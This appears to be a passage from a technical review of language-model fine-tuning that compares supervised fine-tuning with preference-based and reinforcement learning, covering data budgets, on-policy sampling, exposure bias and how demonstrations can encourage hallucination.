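Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, asked whether a developer should spend a data budget on demonstrations or on a better reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue the opening of a film review as positively as possible. One version received SFT on positive reviews. The other was trained with PPO, using the score from a classifier trained on reviews labelled positive or negative as the reward. A classifier trained on all the labels graded the results.

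| Training data | Positive-sentiment score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.489 |
| SFT on 1,000 positive reviews | 0.531 |
| SFT on 10,000 positive reviews | 0.539 |
| PPO, reward learned from 2,000 labels | 0.598 |
| PPO, reward learned from 20,000 labels | 0.605 |

Reinforcement learning with 2,000 labels beat SFT with five times as many examples. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that improving the reward can use data more efficiently than collecting demonstrations, and add that labelling a review is probably easier than writing one. But a tenfold increase in data barely helped either method, so the gap between them did not come from the amount of data. SFT trained GPT-2 to imitate ordinary positive reviews, while the reward was highest for the most positive text, and the grader also measured positivity. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, PPO's score rose to 0.838, and the policy wrote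 stock praise such as "worth watching" regardless of the review it was continuing. The labels also applied to single reviews, so this experiment doesn't test comparisons directly.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested different ways of dividing a fixed number of examples, from 100 to 20,000, between SFT demonstrations and DPO comparisons. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, and no prompt appeared in both stages. Below about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures had a larger share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

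These budgets counted a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive, so the advantage of comparisons did not come from a lower price. When the researchers varied the relative prices, SFT did better only when budgets were small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Counting the two equally does favour comparisons in one way, because each comparison contains two answers and so gives the policy roughly twice as much text. In mathematics, the best mixture also improved only modestly on SFT alone.

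Comparisons could not replace demonstrations entirely. They are of little use when neither answer is close to what the developer wants. DPO applied directly to the pretrained model did poorly, especially in mathematics, where the model tended to answer without showing any steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results by 15 to 20% on analytical tasks such as school mathematics. Ramamurthy and colleagues similarly found that SFT beat reinforcement learning alone on tasks that the pretrained model could hardly do.

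### Matching the number of answers

Neither of those experiments tests the effect of the number of answers that the policy practises on. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, using mathematics problems that a program marks without human preferences. Reinforcement learning, with eight answers generated per problem, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on twelve kinds of task outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in all, did about as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

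Hou and colleagues then gave SFT more data. With about 39,000 answers, the number that reinforcement learning had got right, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. With about 138,000, the number that reinforcement learning had sampled in total, SFT matched it, even though about 98,000 of those answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rare methods for solving problems, and that policies trained on these datasets used such methods more often.

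This is the best evidence for the data-volume explanation, but reinforcement learning helped produce the SFT data. One of the two sources of SFT answers was the model trained by reinforcement learning, and the mixture that beat reinforcement learning took 90% of its answers from that model. The program also provided new information about every answer it checked, which a reward model cannot do.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern without that complication. With one worked solution per mathematics problem, reinforcement learning beat SFT when each model had a single attempt. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone beat both reinforcement learning and SFT followed by reinforcement learning when a model had 8 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. SFT followed by reinforcement learning was still best on a single attempt. Varied demonstrations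 can therefore give a policy more ways to reach the answer, while reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to succeed on the first try.

### When a thousand demonstrations are enough

Small sets of demonstrations can produce competitive assistants, which is evidence against the idea that SFT lost because it was short of data. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on 1,000 carefully curated examples and reported competitive results on a wide range of prompts. Meta's results with Llama 2 also improved notably when it replaced millions of examples from outside sources with a much smaller number of better ones.

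Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. When its researchers checked 180 examples by hand, they found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, so they moved more of the annotation effort to comparisons. But Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate as the number of comparisons grew. This suggests a better version of the volume argument, in which more comparisons keep helping after more demonstrations stop helping. It also means the low cost of comparisons matters less than why demonstrations stop helping so early.

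Good results from 1,000 examples don't rule out a benefit from feedback. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response. Feedback training might remove such responses. They also say that writing examples of this quality takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up, so even a small set of demonstrations can require a lot of work.

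Learning from feedback doesn't need large amounts of data, at least for the online step. Online training kept its lead as Swamy and colleagues cut the number of comparisons.

### When models supply the labels

Many developers can now do without human comparisons. Lambert says that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid paying for human data, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of those companies' preference data comes from people. At early 2025 prices, using GPT-4o to produce as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost about $1,600, and the same number of demonstrations would cost about $3,300. Demonstrations are still twice as expensive, but few developers would choose a training method to save $1,700.

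Cheap AI labels therefore weaken the cost argument, because developers can afford as many demonstrations as comparisons. Sharma and colleagues found that SFT on a strong model's answers did at least as well as feedback from the same model. If feedback still helps when both kinds of label are plentiful, as DPO did for Olmo 3, something other than the number of labels must explain the gain.

A large set of AI comparisons can also contain less information than its size suggests. If the judge model is biased toward long answers, a million of its comparisons will repeat that bias, whereas with a group of people, the errors they don't share will at least cancel out. The bigger advantage of an AI judge is its speed. A vendor takes weeks to deliver human comparisons, and the policy may have changed by then, but an AI judge can compare the policy's latest answers as soon as they are generated.

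## Training on the model's own samples

Judging a policy's latest answers quickly is useful only if the policy learns more from them than from other answers. Many researchers think it does, and credit much of reinforcement learning's success to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained.

The explanation rests on two claims. One is that feedback on a policy's own answers concerns faults the policy has. Suppose a policy invents a source in 20% of its answers, while another model does so in 1%. Among 1,000 pairs of the policy's answers, about 320 will have the fault in only one answer, so a judge's choices can teach the policy to stop. Among 1,000 pairs of the other model's answers, only about 20 will differ in this way. Once the policy rarely invents sources, new samples will differ mostly in its remaining faults.

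The other claim is that the policy can more easily learn from feedback on its own samples. It already gives both answers in a pair fairly often, so training only has to move probability from one to the other. An expert's demonstration may be an answer the policy would almost never write, and making it likely can take a large change to the model, with side effects on other prompts. Neither claim assumes that the samples add information about what people prefer, which they cannot do.

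Exposure bias is the problem that a model trained only on other people's text must continue its own text when used, where an early mistake can lead to more. Training the model on its own samples might fix this. But the on-policy explanation is broader, because it would apply even to one-word answers, where the model never has to continue anything it wrote.

Data can be more or less on-policy. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, distinguish the source of the answers from whether the collection is fixed. Answers sampled from the policy become less on-policy as training changes the model, so a fixed set of the starting model's answers is on-policy for the first steps of training and less so afterwards.

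### The same answers in a different order

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether training on a policy's own samples helps because of what the samples contain or because of when the policy sees them. They used four sets of comparisons: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena votes, and Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and on harmlessness. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled every pair in place of human raters. The offline policies trained on these relabelled pairs. The online policies trained on their own fresh samples, ranked by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same pairs. Both used IPO, a loss closely related to DPO.

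At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly so on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. The team had searched over learning rates and other settings for the offline policies but used one fixed configuration online, so poor tuning of the offline policies can't explain the result.

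They then saved every pair that an online run produced, in order. Training a second policy on these pairs in the same order repeats the online run, so shuffling them tests whether order matters as well as content. Policies trained on the shuffled pairs did barely better than ordinary offline policies, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result. Light shuffling had no effect, but heavier shuffling lowered performance considerably. An answer seems to be most useful at about the stage of training when the policy might have written it.

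Higher-quality answers did not help much either. The team sampled pairs from the finished online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the 11-billion-parameter model choose between the answers in each pair. They then trained a new policy offline on these pairs, starting from the SFT model, and it improved only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better. This is good evidence for the claim about reachable changes, because a policy learns little from a choice between two excellent answers if it would write neither.

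The importance of order depended on the loss, however. When Tang and colleagues applied SFT to the better answer in each pair, without pushing against the worse one, training on shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training. As policies grew to as many as 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online pairs also narrowed on two of the three tasks, while the gap between online and ordinary offline training closed more slowly. The study had one T5 model learn the preferences of a larger T5 model, which is probably easier than learning those of people, so the online policies may have had a better judge than they would in practice.

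### How far the policy has to move

Fresh training samples should matter less if the policy already writes the best answers often. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* tested this with rewards that depended only on an answer's length, so the researchers knew the true score. In one task, the shortest answers were best, and the starting model rarely wrote them. In another, the best answers were close to the average length in the data, 203 tokens.

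The researchers varied how stale the samples were by changing how many answers the policy generated before training on them. Each update used 64 answers. If the policy generated 64 at a time, every update used fresh ones. If it generated 256, the last of the four updates used answers from a policy three updates old. Fresher samples gave faster progress and a higher true reward when the shortest answers were best, but made little difference when average-length answers were best.

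Fresh samples gave an even larger advantage when the researchers truncated 95% of the answers in the comparison data so that they no longer resembled the starting model's output. Fresh samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on ordinary instructions.

This pattern is possible because the policy is sampled again after each update, so small improvements add up. When its samples contain hardly any excellent answers, the policy can learn little from any one batch, but each batch contains answers slightly better than the last, all of which the policy can produce. The paper also suggests that Sharma and colleagues saw so little benefit from AI feedback partly because, after SFT on the critic's own answers, the policy was already likely to write the answers the critic preferred.

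PPO could reuse each batch of samples for eight updates without losing performance, because it limits the influence of answers whose probability has already changed a lot. SFT on the best of several samples has no such limit. It gained from a second update on each batch, but too many updates pulled the policy back towards the older version that had written the answers.

### Own samples without a reward model

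RLHF combines training on the model's own samples with a reward model and a reverse KL term, so its success does not show which of these matters. Two studies from 2026 trained on the model's own samples without a reward model.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for shortening the reasoning that models write before answering mathematics problems. The method samples eight attempts at each problem from the current policy, keeps those that are correct and within 3,500 tokens, and applies the ordinary SFT loss to them. It cut the average output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 over five benchmarks, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%.

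They then made the data staler by having the policy write enough attempts for 50 training steps at once. They filtered the attempts in the same way, trained on them for one pass, and repeated the cycle seven times. A 7-billion-parameter model trained like this shortened its answers only modestly and lost a lot of accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Both versions used the same program to check answers, so the difference came from the age of the samples.

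The size of the effect is surprising, since even the stale answers came from the same model no more than 50 steps earlier. But the policy was changing quickly, and training on answers of a length it had already abandoned would pull it back towards that length. That would explain the modest shortening, but not the lost accuracy. The study also measured only one kind of change, towards shorter answers, and Zhao and colleagues tested the stale version on one model and one benchmark. They conclude that on-policy data is the main reason their method works. The evidence supports this for reasoning that a program can check, but less so for answers judged by people's preferences.

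*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations for on-policy training. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. Here both are versions of the same model, but only the teacher's prompt includes a demonstration for the problem. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems on a software tool-use test without demonstrations and 100% with them. This teacher was also closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

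A good teacher could improve the student even on text the student did not write. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained two more students offline on the teacher's answers, one by SFT and one by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both did better than a student trained by SFT on the original demonstrations, but neither matched the student trained on-policy. This is more direct evidence for the on-policy explanation than a comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning, although it covers only one task. The teacher may also have differed between the on-policy and offline runs. In on-policy training its parameters normally followed a moving average of the student's, so it could improve, while the offline students learned from a fixed set of answers.

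In another experiment, the demonstrations encouraged the wrong change. They contained no reasoning, but were used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on medical questions. SFT shortened the model's average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. On-policy self-distillation shortened the output only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

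The method also has limits that the on-policy explanation would predict. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty getting a model that did not write out its reasoning to start doing so, because such a model rarely produces anything that training can build on. A 3-billion-parameter model, which made poor use of the demonstrations in its prompt, did worse with this method than with SFT. Training also took about four times as long as SFT because the student had to write its own answers.

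### Changing one factor at a time

Much of the wider case for on-policy data comes from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In a much-cited 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in the title. *Retaining by Doing* links on-policy data to less forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities during new training). These comparisons usually change the source of the answers, the training objective, the kind and amount of supervision, and the optimisation settings all at once, so they can't show which change produced the benefit. Hou and colleagues had already closed most of a generalisation gap by giving SFT as many answers as reinforcement learning had sampled.

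Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the factors independently. They also used distillation, because a teacher can give next-token probabilities after any piece of text, whoever wrote it. Their training loss was

L = E[average over positions of D(student's next-token probabilities, teacher's next-token probabilities)]

where the expectation runs over prompts and over answers from a chosen source. The source could be the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy), and D could be the forward or the reverse KL. On-policy training usually goes with the reverse KL and off-policy training with the forward KL, but nothing in this loss requires it. They also compared two learning rates, which set the size of each training step: 0.00001 and 0.00005.

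The teachers were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion. The students trained on medical questions, science questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each run had 150 steps, and the researchers repeated it three times. They measured forgetting by the change in average score on seven benchmarks unrelated to the training task.

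| Factor | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | Best mean accuracy | Student's own 72%, teacher's 73% |
| KL direction | Range of accuracy across the other settings | Forward 71–73%, reverse 35–72% |
| Learning rate | Change on the seven other benchmarks | Lower rate: at most 1.3 points; higher rate: a fall of 11.2–14.0 points |
| Learning rate | Share of parameters that barely changed | Lower rate: 85.3–89.6%; higher rate: 51.9–60.0% |

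Training on the model's own samples gave no consistent advantage in accuracy or forgetting. With the forward KL, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting and barely reduced accuracy. At equal learning rates, training on the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting than training on the model's own samples in nearly every comparison on Countdown, the opposite of what the on-policy explanation predicts.

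The reverse KL was so erratic because, as in the earlier two-answer example, it strongly lowers the probability of outputs that are unlikely under the target but barely raises the probability of outputs to which the policy gives too little. For single tokens, the forward KL's gradient on a score is bounded, while the reverse KL's can be arbitrarily large, which can make training unstable. The reverse KL also mostly corrects text the student is already likely to write, so it depends more on training with the student's own samples.

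To test this, Piskorz and colleagues blended the two models' probabilities to create sources of training text that ranged from more teacher-like than the teacher to more student-like than the student. With the forward KL, accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80% across the range and varied by only 5.2 points at the lower learning rate. With the reverse KL at that rate, accuracy was much better when the text came from the student's side of the range. At the higher rate, training with the reverse KL was unstable and sometimes collapsed. These results also held when they stopped limiting update size and when they estimated the KL from sampled tokens.

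Tang and colleagues found something similar with comparisons. Stale answers hurt performance only a little when the loss just raised the probability of good answers, but hurt it a lot when the loss also lowered the probability of bad ones. Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't fit this pattern, since their loss only raised probabilities and still did badly on stale data.

### Where own samples still helped

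Training on their own samples did help the students with harder problems. The students trained on Countdown puzzles with three numbers, then tried puzzles with four without further training. Those trained on more student-like text solved 10 to 15% more of the four-number puzzles under both KL directions, and Qwen models showed the same trend. This is the study's best support for the claim that on-policy data improves generalisation.

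The advantage in generalisation straight after distillation did not reliably last through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the students 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, with a program checking the answers. Students that had trained on the teacher's text then scored highest, even though they had started near zero on the harder puzzles.

Training on their own samples also limited what the students copied from the teacher. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, the students began to answer in Spanish under every setting except on-policy training with the reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the teacher, when continuing the student's English text, still gave English words enough probability for the student to keep using them. This illustrates how on-policy training makes smaller changes to the student, which is useful if the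 copied trait is incidental but a drawback if the student is meant to learn it.

Answer length may matter too. The teacher's answers in the main experiments averaged between 94 and 135 tokens. On mathematics problems, where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens, on-policy training with the reverse KL had the best accuracy at the lower learning rate. The researchers ran each mathematics setting only once, so they treat this result as suggestive.

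### What this changes about earlier comparisons

Piskorz and colleagues conclude that most of the reported differences between SFT and reinforcement learning are hard to attribute to the source of the answers alone. This is a particular problem for claims about forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, tuned each baseline to do as well as possible on the new task and then compared how much the models had forgotten. If that procedure chose a high learning rate for SFT, some of the forgetting came from the learning rate, not the demonstrations.

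The criticism applies less to comparisons that held the loss fixed. Tang and colleagues used the same loss for online and offline training. So did Swamy and colleagues, who found that online training lost its advantage over offline DPO when the offline comparisons also came from the SFT policy's own samples. There is still evidence, then, that in preference training a policy learns more from answers like its own.

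The distillation study can't settle whether this explains the success of RLHF, because it involved no human feedback. A student can learn from the teacher's probabilities what it should have written at every position in any text, including alternatives that appear in neither model's answer. A reward model scores only whole answers, so the policy learns about a fault only when a scored answer contains it. The source of the answers should therefore matter more with feedback than it did in the distillation study. RLHF also minimises a reverse KL, the direction for which the student's own text mattered most in that study, but over whole answers rather than token by token.

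The teachers were also much stronger than the students, whereas RLHF can be useful when no stronger model exists to supply probabilities. A reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes, as the preference model did during online training in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Fresh samples keep feedback relevant to the policy's current faults, but training on them also moves the policy toward outputs for which that feedback is less reliable.

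## Exposure bias and compounding errors

Exposure bias arises when a model trained on other people's text has to continue its own. It is a more specific reason why a model might gain from training on its own samples. How much it matters depends on whether errors build up over a long answer.

### How errors compound in imitation learning

The idea of compounding errors comes from imitation learning, where a machine learns a task by copying an expert. A learner driving a car may drift slightly and see views of the road that never appeared in the expert's data. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors can compound, so that the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

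Suppose that a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert met. Then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The policy can make a mistake at each of T steps, with probability ε each time, and one mistake can raise the cost of every later step by as much as 1, so the expected total cost can grow as T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the cost does grow this fast for some tasks.

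The bound improves if ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets itself into:

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only linearly with T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears.

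The learner has to train on the situations its own actions lead to if it is to have a low error rate in them. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert says what to do in each situation the learner reached, the learner retrains with these answers added to its data, and the process repeats.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Suppose a model picks a wrong token with probability 0.001 when the text so far is sound. The table shows the expected number of wrong tokens under three assumptions about what happens after a mistake. In the middle case, each later token has a one-in-twenty chance of putting the answer back on track.

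| Length of answer | Never recovers | Recovers after about 20 tokens | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 500 tokens | 107 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 tokens | about 4,000 | 98 | 5 |

For a 500-token answer, T²ε is 250 and Tε is 0.5. The quadratic bound is more than twice the expected number of errors even if the model never recovers from a mistake. In that case, the share of wrong tokens rises from under 3% in a short answer to 80% in a very long one. If the model recovers after about 20 tokens, the share levels off at 2%. Errors therefore compound over a whole answer only if recovery takes about as long as the answer.

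### Attempts to fix it in text generation

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trace the claim about text generation to two 2015 papers, by Bengio and colleagues and by Ranzato and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the human-written words that the model conditions on with the model's own predictions, and more of them as training goes on. But the target is still the next word of the human text, which may not sensibly follow what the model has just written.

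Ranzato and colleagues avoided that mismatch by letting the model write its own text and using reinforcement learning to raise a score for the whole output. This is close to RLHF, except that a formula computes the score instead of a reward model.

Another solution is to distill on the student's own text, as Agarwal and colleagues did in 2023 with generalized knowledge distillation. As Song and Zheng describe it, the engineer chooses what fraction of the training answers come from the student. This resembles DAgger with a model as the expert. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

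RLHF gives the policy less help than DAgger does, because nobody shows the policy what an expert would write next.

### Whether language models recover

To test whether errors accumulate, He and colleagues varied the text that a model had to continue. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it a passage of 20 to 60 tokens, either real Wikipedia text or its own writing, and had it write the next 20. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have done much better after real text, and the difference should have grown with the passage's length.

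Automatic quality scores were at most about 1% better when the model continued real text than when it continued its own, and the gap did not clearly widen as the preceding text got longer. Human raters scored the continuations 3.74 out of 5 after 20 tokens of real text and 3.72 after 20 tokens of the model's own. After 60 tokens, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted the passage differed by about 3% at every length.

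The automatic scores are insensitive, since scrambling the order of every word in the passage changed one of them by only 6 to 10%. The researchers therefore also measured how far the model's next-word probabilities were from the true ones, which they knew because they used a larger model in place of human writers. The distance was 1 to 3% greater after the model's own text than after real text, and almost 90% greater after scrambled text. The effect of scrambling faded as the model wrote more.

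These results are good evidence against the claim that language models drift into worse and worse prose, but weaker evidence about an assistant's answers. The model only had to write plausible encyclopedia text, so it could invent a date, stay consistent with it and still score well. In a mathematical solution, a model may return to fluent prose after a wrong step and still reach the wrong answer. The passages were also short, at most about 100 tokens in the extra tests, and the model was tiny by current standards.

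He et al. also examined a model trained without conditioning on human-written text. As expected from that training, it continued its own text better than real text, but its overall quality was still worse than that of an ordinarily trained model, so removing exposure bias does not by itself make a model write better.

### Recovering without deleting

Swamy and colleagues argue that the usual case for training a learner on its own mistakes does not obviously apply to language models unless they can backtrack, because a language model can otherwise only add tokens. A driver who drifts, by contrast, can steer back, and the earlier drift may do no harm.

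How much this matters depends on u, which measures how much worse a mistake makes the outcome if an expert takes over afterwards. If a model writes a wrong date in an essay, an expert could correct it in the next sentence, and a tolerant reader would hardly mind. If the task forbids a certain word and the model has used it, no continuation can fix the mistake. Models that reason before they answer have more room to recover, because they can notice a mistake in their reasoning and leave it out of the answer. Demonstrations rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction, so SFT on them gives a model little practice at correcting itself. Reinforcement learning can reward a correction whenever the policy happens to make one.

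RLHF could also reduce the damage from early mistakes by teaching a policy to avoid them, without teaching it to recover. Suppose a model often begins "There are three reasons" and then can produce only two. RLHF can lower the probability of that opening even if the model never gets better at finding a third reason. The reward model does not have to locate the mistake, as long as answers with that opening tend to score worse than others.

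### What newer theory says about length

The T²ε bound takes the error rate per token as given, but the error rate depends on training, and longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how the learner's performance depends on the number of demonstrations, n. For the ordinary SFT loss, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that

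expert's score − learner's score ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the range of possible scores for a whole answer, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length T does not appear. If a judge grades each answer from 0 to 1, R is 1 however long the answer is.

The proof works because the SFT loss, summed over the tokens, is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. Training therefore limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the answer. Until the first departure, the two have written the same text, so it makes no difference whether the learner trained on the expert's text or its own. Foster and colleagues extend the result to experts who vary their answers, though the learner improves more slowly as n grows. They also prove that, without further assumptions, having the expert label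 situations the learner itself reaches cannot improve on these guarantees.

The guarantees hold only if the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do, and can represent the expert exactly. In experiments that met both conditions, imitation did not get worse with longer tasks for a simulated walker or an Atari game, and it improved on the Atari game. But when a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order, imitation got worse with length. The researchers attribute this to the task itself becoming harder. The expert network's weights also grew with length, which they take as a sign of greater complexity.

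Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied models that cannot represent the expert exactly. They measure the difference between two distributions over whole answers by the Hellinger distance, which limits how much the average score can differ when scores run from 0 to 1. In some cases, next-token training finds a policy whose squared distance from the expert is larger than that of the best policy the model can represent, by a factor proportional to the answer's length. If the best policy is at distance 0.01 and answers are 500 tokens long, the distance after next-token training is about 0.22, ignoring constants. The average score is then guaranteed to be within only 0.22 of the expert's, instead of within 0.01.

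That brings compounding errors back, and the condition is realistic. No model can represent everything its demonstrators know and do. Training a model on its own text isn't a complete fix, because Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those that DAgger-like methods use, has this weakness in the worst case. The proof doesn't cover rewards for whole answers, so RLHF might do better.

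### How much of RLHF's gain it could explain

One argument attributes much of RLHF's gain to correcting exposure bias. It starts from the Llama 2 plot of reward-model scores, in which the SFT model trained on Meta's own annotations already scores close to the RLHF versions. A policy can outperform its demonstrators only if the reward model is accurate and the demonstrations leave room for improvement. Over-optimisation casts doubt on the reward model's accuracy, and developers prepare their demonstrations carefully, which may leave little room. If RLHF cannot go far beyond the demonstrators, most of its gain must come from bringing the policy up to their level, and exposure bias could explain why SFT fell short of it.

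The plot is weak support for this because it shows that the remaining gain in score was small, but not where the gain came from. Removing careless answers would produce the same plot. And if the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, as Meta's researchers found, there was little exposure bias left to correct.

Other studies limit how much exposure bias can explain. Curing it would at best turn the SFT model into a perfect imitator of its demonstrators, which would win half its comparisons with them. WebGPT's plain SFT model trailed its demonstrators by more than PPO gained, so exposure bias could account for all of that gain. In the summarisation study, the supervised model won 43% of comparisons with the Reddit authors and the feedback model won 61%, a gain of 0.73 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Getting from 43% to 50% accounts for 0.28 of that, so exposure bias could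 explain at most just under two fifths of the gain.

Even that share is probably too high. The supervised model may have lost to the authors for other reasons, and the reference summaries averaged only 35 tokens. At the error rate assumed in the table, a 35-token summary would contain fewer than one wrong token on average, even if the model never recovered from an error.

One test of the compounding-error explanation is whether RLHF's advantage over SFT grows with answer length. The test would have to control for judges' preference for long answers, and longer tasks may also be harder, as in the bracket experiment. Even if errors were independent and never compounded, an error rate of 0.001 per token would put a mistake in about 5% of 50-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers. A policy that only made fewer errors at every position would also gain more on long answers, so a growing advantage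 is necessary for the explanation but not enough to confirm it.

The method of He and colleagues would test whether exposure bias explains the RLHF policy's advantage over the SFT policy. Researchers could have both policies continue partial answers of various lengths, some written by people and some by the SFT policy. If exposure bias is the cause, the SFT policy should do much worse after its own text than after human text, and this gap should grow with the length of the text. The RLHF policy should have a much smaller gap. If the RLHF policy leads by the same margin after human text as after the SFT policy's text, its advantage has another source.

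Another test is to train a policy on its own text without any information about preferences, and distillation comes close to this. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, training on the student's own answers had no consistent advantage when answers were short, but did better in one tentative result on much longer mathematics answers. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, though the longer answers were also on a different subject.

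## Demonstrations that assume knowledge the model lacks

A demonstration that states a fact the model never learned can encourage the model to hallucinate, or state something false as if it were fact. This can happen even if the demonstration is flawless and only one word long, whereas errors need a long answer to compound. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote it up that April in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

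### The argument

The Decoder, a news site that covered the talk, reports that Schulman pictured a pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. If the training data asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", the model already has this fact, so it learns to report what it knows. If the data also asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", never appeared in pretraining, the model learns to name a film whether or not it knows one. This can happen even though the answer is correct, because the person who wrote it had no way to see what the model knew.

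Goldberg argues that when a demonstration gives an answer the model doesn't know, the model may memorise the question and answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. If it generalises instead, it learns to make things up. His argument covers only questions that the model must answer from memory, not creative writing or tasks in which the prompt supplies the facts, such as summarising. He considers reinforcement learning necessary for questions from memory, and he finds this reason more important than his separate point that demonstrations contain no negative feedback.

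Suppose the model considers ten film titles equally likely, and every demonstration names the right one. The expected SFT loss is lowest, at 2.3 nats, when the model gives each title a probability of 10%. Moving half of the probability to "I don't know" would raise the loss by 0.69, because the demonstrations never include that answer. A model that minimizes the loss therefore picks a title at random and states it as firmly as someone who knew the answer.

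Leo Gao described this effect in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. An imitator that lacks information its demonstrator had will in effect guess the missing part, then act as if it had observed it. Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because the loss does not reward them for matching their confidence to their accuracy. An imitator that knows more than its demonstrator has the opposite problem and leaves out some of what it knows. Goldberg points out that a model trained on another model's answers can have both problems, since each model knows things the other doesn't.

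### When an answer is worth giving

Now suppose that the policy writes its own answer and receives +1 if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −2 if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

This is above zero only when p is greater than two thirds. Suppose the policy faces 100 questions of three kinds:

| Chance of being right | Questions | Total score if it answers | Total score if it abstains |
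|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | +42.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 30 | −15 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | −34 | 0 |

A policy that answers every question gets 64.5 right on average and scores −6.5, while one that answers only the first kind gets 47.5 right and scores 42.5. The policy does not need to be given the figures in the first column. When its sampled answers to some kind of question are mostly wrong, abstaining scores better than answering, so training makes abstaining more likely. This carries over to new questions only if the model has some internal sign of whether it is likely to be right. Schulman thought models do have one, at least for simple questions.

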